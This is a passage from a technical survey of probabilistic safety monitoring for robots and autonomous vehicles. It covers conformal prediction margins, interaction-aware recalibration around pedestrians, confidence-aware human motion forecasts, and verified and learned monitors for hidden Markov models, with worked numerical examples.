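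The indirect method puts a margin around each future step and computes the worst robustness inside those margins. It shows which part of the formula is at risk, but it has to divide the permitted failure probability, δ, by the number of steps. In one test, a simulated F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. That left a permitted failure probability of 0.025 per cent for each step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The test had 5,680, and at that number the margin at every step is the largest error in the data.

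The direct method's bound held in 96 of 100 test flights. For two self-driving controllers and two requirements, it held in 92 to 98 of 100 simulated drives. These results are consistent with the 95 per cent target, but neither test included a person who could react to the machine.

### When the machine changes what people do

A person's reactions can break exchangeability. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Recordings of such crossings are not exchangeable with a situation in which the car accelerates, because the pedestrian may then decide not to cross. The car plans using a margin around the pedestrian's forecast path, but the right size for that margin depends on what the car plans to do.

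Even extra caution can cause the problem. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, consider a robot whose engineers collect calibration data before giving it any safety margin. Once they add the margin, the robot takes wider detours, the people around it move differently, and the errors measured during calibration no longer apply. Similarly, after an insulin controller cuts a dose because of a forecast, the patient's glucose is no longer comparable with calibration runs in which the controller left the dose unchanged.

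One remedy is to simulate the reactions. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, first plan a route as though the forecasts were perfect. They then simulate how the crowd would respond to that route, calibrate the margins on the simulated responses, and plan again. The robot repeats this a few times before it moves. In 100 simulated crossings of a crowd of ten, the main results were:

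| How the robot gets its margins | Forecasts within the margins for all five steps | Runs that reached the goal without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated in advance, without a robot in the crowd | 85% | 99% | 11.35 s |
| Adjusted during the run, cautious version | 91% | 98% | 11.66 s |
| Calibrated on simulated reactions, three rounds | 93% | 98% | 11.12 s |

The permitted failure probability was 5 per cent per step, so the union bound gives a minimum coverage of 75 per cent over five steps. All three methods averaged more than this, including the one that ignored people's reactions. Better coverage did not lead to fewer collisions in this test, although 100 runs are too few to detect a small difference.

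Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the robot keeps clear of everybody: 1 minus the product of the failure probability per person and step, the number of people and the number of steps. For their crowd of ten, this gives 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5, or −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95 per cent guarantee would need a failure probability of 0.1 per cent. The proof also requires the plan and the simulated reactions to have settled, but the program stops after a fixed number of rounds. The same collision-avoidance algorithm, ORCA, controlled the people in both the calibration and the tests. Huang and colleagues expect real people to behave differently, and leave experiments with them to future work.

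Binny and Dixit recalibrate on data collected with the current controller, change the margin, and repeat. They prove that the process settles if the combined effect of two sensitivities is less than 1. One is how strongly people's movements respond to a change in the margin, and the other is how strongly the margin responds to a change in people's movements. For example, if the first correction adds 10 centimetres and each later one is 60 per cent as large as the last, the margin grows by 10, 6, 3.6 centimetres and so on, and settles 25 centimetres above where it started. If each correction were 20 per cent larger than the last, the margin would grow without limit. The safety guarantee applies to the behaviour the process settles on. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods.

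Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee at every update, without waiting for the process to settle. They start with a margin known to be safe, such as 2 metres, and observe how people move under the current plan. Before changing the plan, they take the margin the data support and add an allowance for how far the change could move people from their observed paths. If the data support 1.2 metres and the change could shift a pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, the next margin is 1.5 metres.

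The allowance requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the machine, and engineers usually don't have one. The method's formula also requires at least 600 runs before each update for engineers to be 95 per cent sure that a particular calibration set gives at least 95 per cent coverage. That is feasible for a delivery robot on a busy route but not for a robot that helps one patient with three meals a day.

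*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) mentions other changes, unrelated to the machine, in traffic density, visibility and social norms. Its proposed method uses a generative model to produce calibration data for the new conditions, and widens the margin to allow for differences between generated and real data. The tests again used simulated pedestrians controlled by ORCA.

### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

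A conformal margin calibrated in advance stays the same when a person starts to behave strangely. The forecast in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead widens within a step or two. It is based on a model of a walker as noisily rational, meaning that the walker usually takes the most direct step towards a goal but sometimes takes another. The probability of each step comes from the softmax function, as in the pedestrian study, but with a parameter β equal to 1 divided by the temperature, so a higher β makes the most direct step more likely.

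Cognitive scientists usually interpret β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model. Somebody who walks around spilt coffee is acting sensibly, but a robot whose model leaves out the coffee will predict their path badly and should be careful.

The robot updates its confidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight of each value of β by the probability it gave to the observed step and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there are four directions and two versions of the model. The confident version gives 94 per cent to the direct route and 2 per cent to each other direction, and the unsure version gives 25 per cent to all four. Both start with a weight of 0.5. If the walker turns left, the weight of the confident version becomes

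0.5 × 0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.074

or about 7 per cent. The next forecast mixes the two versions according to their weights:

| What the robot has seen | Weight of the confident version | Forecast for the direct route | Forecast for each other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% | 14% |
| One unexpected step | 7% | 30% | 23% |
| Then one direct step | 23% | 41% | 20% |
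| Then another direct step | 53% | 62% | 13% |

One unexpected step makes the forecast much wider, and two ordinary steps return it to its earlier width. The full system uses about ten values of β. Between observations, it also moves their weights slightly towards equality, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

The study's robot, a small quadcopter, rejects any path point where the probability of a collision is above 1 per cent. A separate worst-case calculation limits how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path, so the 1 per cent covers only the uncertainty about where the person will be. The limit applies to each moment separately, because computing the risk for a whole path would take too long. Fisac and colleagues instead use the risk at the path's most dangerous moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic. By the union bound, ten moments at 1 per cent each could carry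 a combined risk of up to 10 per cent. They rely on the quadcopter to replan as the person moves, which is reasonable in practice but does not guarantee that the risk for the whole flight stays within 1 per cent.

The experiments used 48 recorded walks by 16 people. A simulated quadcopter flew through each recording with β fixed at a low value, fixed at a high value, or updated:

- When people walked straight to a goal known to the robot, all three versions did about equally well.
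- When people walked around a coffee spill unknown to the robot, the updating version kept a greater distance than the other two and also arrived sooner.
- When people walked to a goal unknown to the robot, the three versions kept similar distances, but the updating version was several seconds faster.

The recorded walks are better evidence about human movement than the ORCA simulations, because real people took them. But a recorded person cannot react to a quadcopter, and the model also assumes that people ignore it. Fisac and colleagues did fly a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

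Later versions changed the set of hypotheses. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (*Online Update*, 2022) uses only two levels. The high level reproduces the original forecast, and designers set the low one by how much unexpected movement they want to guard against. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), the robot estimates whether a person is concerned about danger or acts at random.

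*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier robots had to move slowly because the forecasts took so long, and that their demonstrations involved at most two people. The new version represents the forecast as a large number of simulated walkers. For each walker, the program samples a goal and a value of β from the robot's current beliefs, then simulates random steps based on them. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once, producing 125 forecasts a second, 300 times faster than an equivalent program on an ordinary processor.

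Lu and colleagues tested a real robot among several people with different goals. The faster forecasts let the robot respond to small changes in how people move, but they do not make its safety rule stricter. In the paper's main example, the planner adds a large penalty wherever the probability of a collision reaches 10 per cent, ten times the limit in the 2018 study.

### Monitors for states that nobody can see

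All these forecasts start from sensor measurements, such as a position or a glucose reading. Sometimes, though, sensors cannot measure the dangerous state directly. A hidden Markov model represents this case as a Markov chain in which the monitor receives only an observation from each state, and several states may produce the same observation.

van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor reports "dry" or "icy", and it also reports "icy" when the car has left the road. After the readings dry, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 10 per cent. The readings dry, icy, icy occur in 22 out of 40 cases. The car is still on the ice in 9 of these and off the road in 13, so the risk is 13/22, or 59 per cent. The last reading is the same in both sequences, which is why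 the monitor needs a memory.

If the alarm threshold is 25 per cent, a small automaton that raises the alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for sequences of up to three readings, meaning that it raises the alarm for every sequence with a risk above the threshold and for none with a risk below it. A correct monitor can still give the wrong result for an individual car. This one raises no alarm after one icy reading, although one car in ten has already left the road, and 41 per cent of its alarms after the sequence dry, icy, icy are for cars that are still on the road.

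Checking whether an automaton is correct is coNP-complete, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely. Van der Maas and Junges built a program that constructs monitors and proves them correct. It uses the same kind of automaton learning that produced the 13-state driver, and after each attempt it searches exhaustively for misclassified sequences. The largest proofs cover 10²² sequences, for models with thousands of states. But the engineer has to supply the exact hidden Markov model, and nobody has one for a driver whose attention is the hidden state.

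Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn the model from sample runs and give each transition a range of probabilities, as in the robust MDPs described earlier. Each range starts out wide and narrows as data arrive. For example, suppose a range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and has a weight equal to 10 observations. If the system then visits the state 100 times and makes the transition 30 times, the new limits are

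(10 × 0.1 + 30) ÷ 110 = 0.28 and (10 × 0.9 + 30) ÷ 110 = 0.35

If new data conflict with the existing range, the program gives the old range less weight and so adapts faster. At runtime, the monitor reports the highest risk possible under any combination of probabilities within the ranges.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, and that the monitor converges to the best one possible with the available observations. Both results require the learned model to have the same states as the real system, so they would not apply to a model of a driver that leaves out fatigue.

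The result also holds only in the limit. The monitor never underestimates the risk if every true probability lies within its range, but a finite sample does not guarantee this. In the example, 30 transitions in 100 visits are consistent with a true probability of 0.38, which is outside the new range. More data do not necessarily help, because this rule narrows the ranges in proportion to the number of visits, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number.

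In the experiments, the probability ranges mostly worked as intended. The test systems included an aircraft landing while vehicles crossed the runway, one robot avoiding another, and a game of snakes and ladders. In a typical case, a monitor using single learned probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor using ranges almost always overestimated it. The ranges also helped in situations so rare that the program had hardly any data on them.

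Skurka and colleagues then compared their monitor with two that learn directly from observations without building a model. One used regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction. Both were less accurate. Skurka and colleagues attribute the poor result for conformal prediction to a design meant for systems without randomness, so it is not evidence against conformal prediction in general. On all but one of the systems they analysed in detail, the monitor with ranges missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with only modestly more false alarms. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner could not see some of the variables.

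The method did not scale well. On an aircraft model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and on a model twice that size the program did not finish within 12 hours. For a smaller system, each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for single probabilities and 0.003 for regression. None of the experiments used data about people.

### Assumptions, guarantees and false alarms

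| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees | When it raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout flowpipe | The spread of repeated forecasts reflects the real error | Nothing about how often the real values stay inside | The flowpipe is wider than the real error |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable | An average limit on how often forecasts are too optimistic | The forecasting program is inaccurate, so the margin is large |
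| Conformal prediction with reactions | A known limit on people's reactions, or a process that settles | The same kind of limit, after each update or once the process settles | The allowance for reactions is larger than the reactions |
| Confidence-aware forecast | People pursue goals on a list, with some randomness | No limit for a whole path | Somebody makes a harmless detour |
| Verified hidden Markov monitor | The exact model is known | Correct alarms for every sequence up to a fixed length | The threshold is low, so many alarms concern safe cases |
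| Hidden Markov monitor with learned ranges | The model has the right states | Convergence to the ideal monitor with unlimited data | Data are scarce, so the ranges are wide |

None of these guarantees limits false alarms about individual people. A conformal monitor with a useless forecasting program meets its guarantee by almost never reporting that it is safe to proceed. If each alarm hands control to a backup controller, the machine is safe but rarely completes its task.

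A confidence-aware forecast reacts faster than conformal prediction but lacks its measured coverage. An engineer could combine the two by calibrating the confidence-aware forecast on recorded walks, so that the margin covers both ordinary steps and surprises. The calibration would be valid only while people behave as they did in the recordings, and frequent false alarms can change how they behave.
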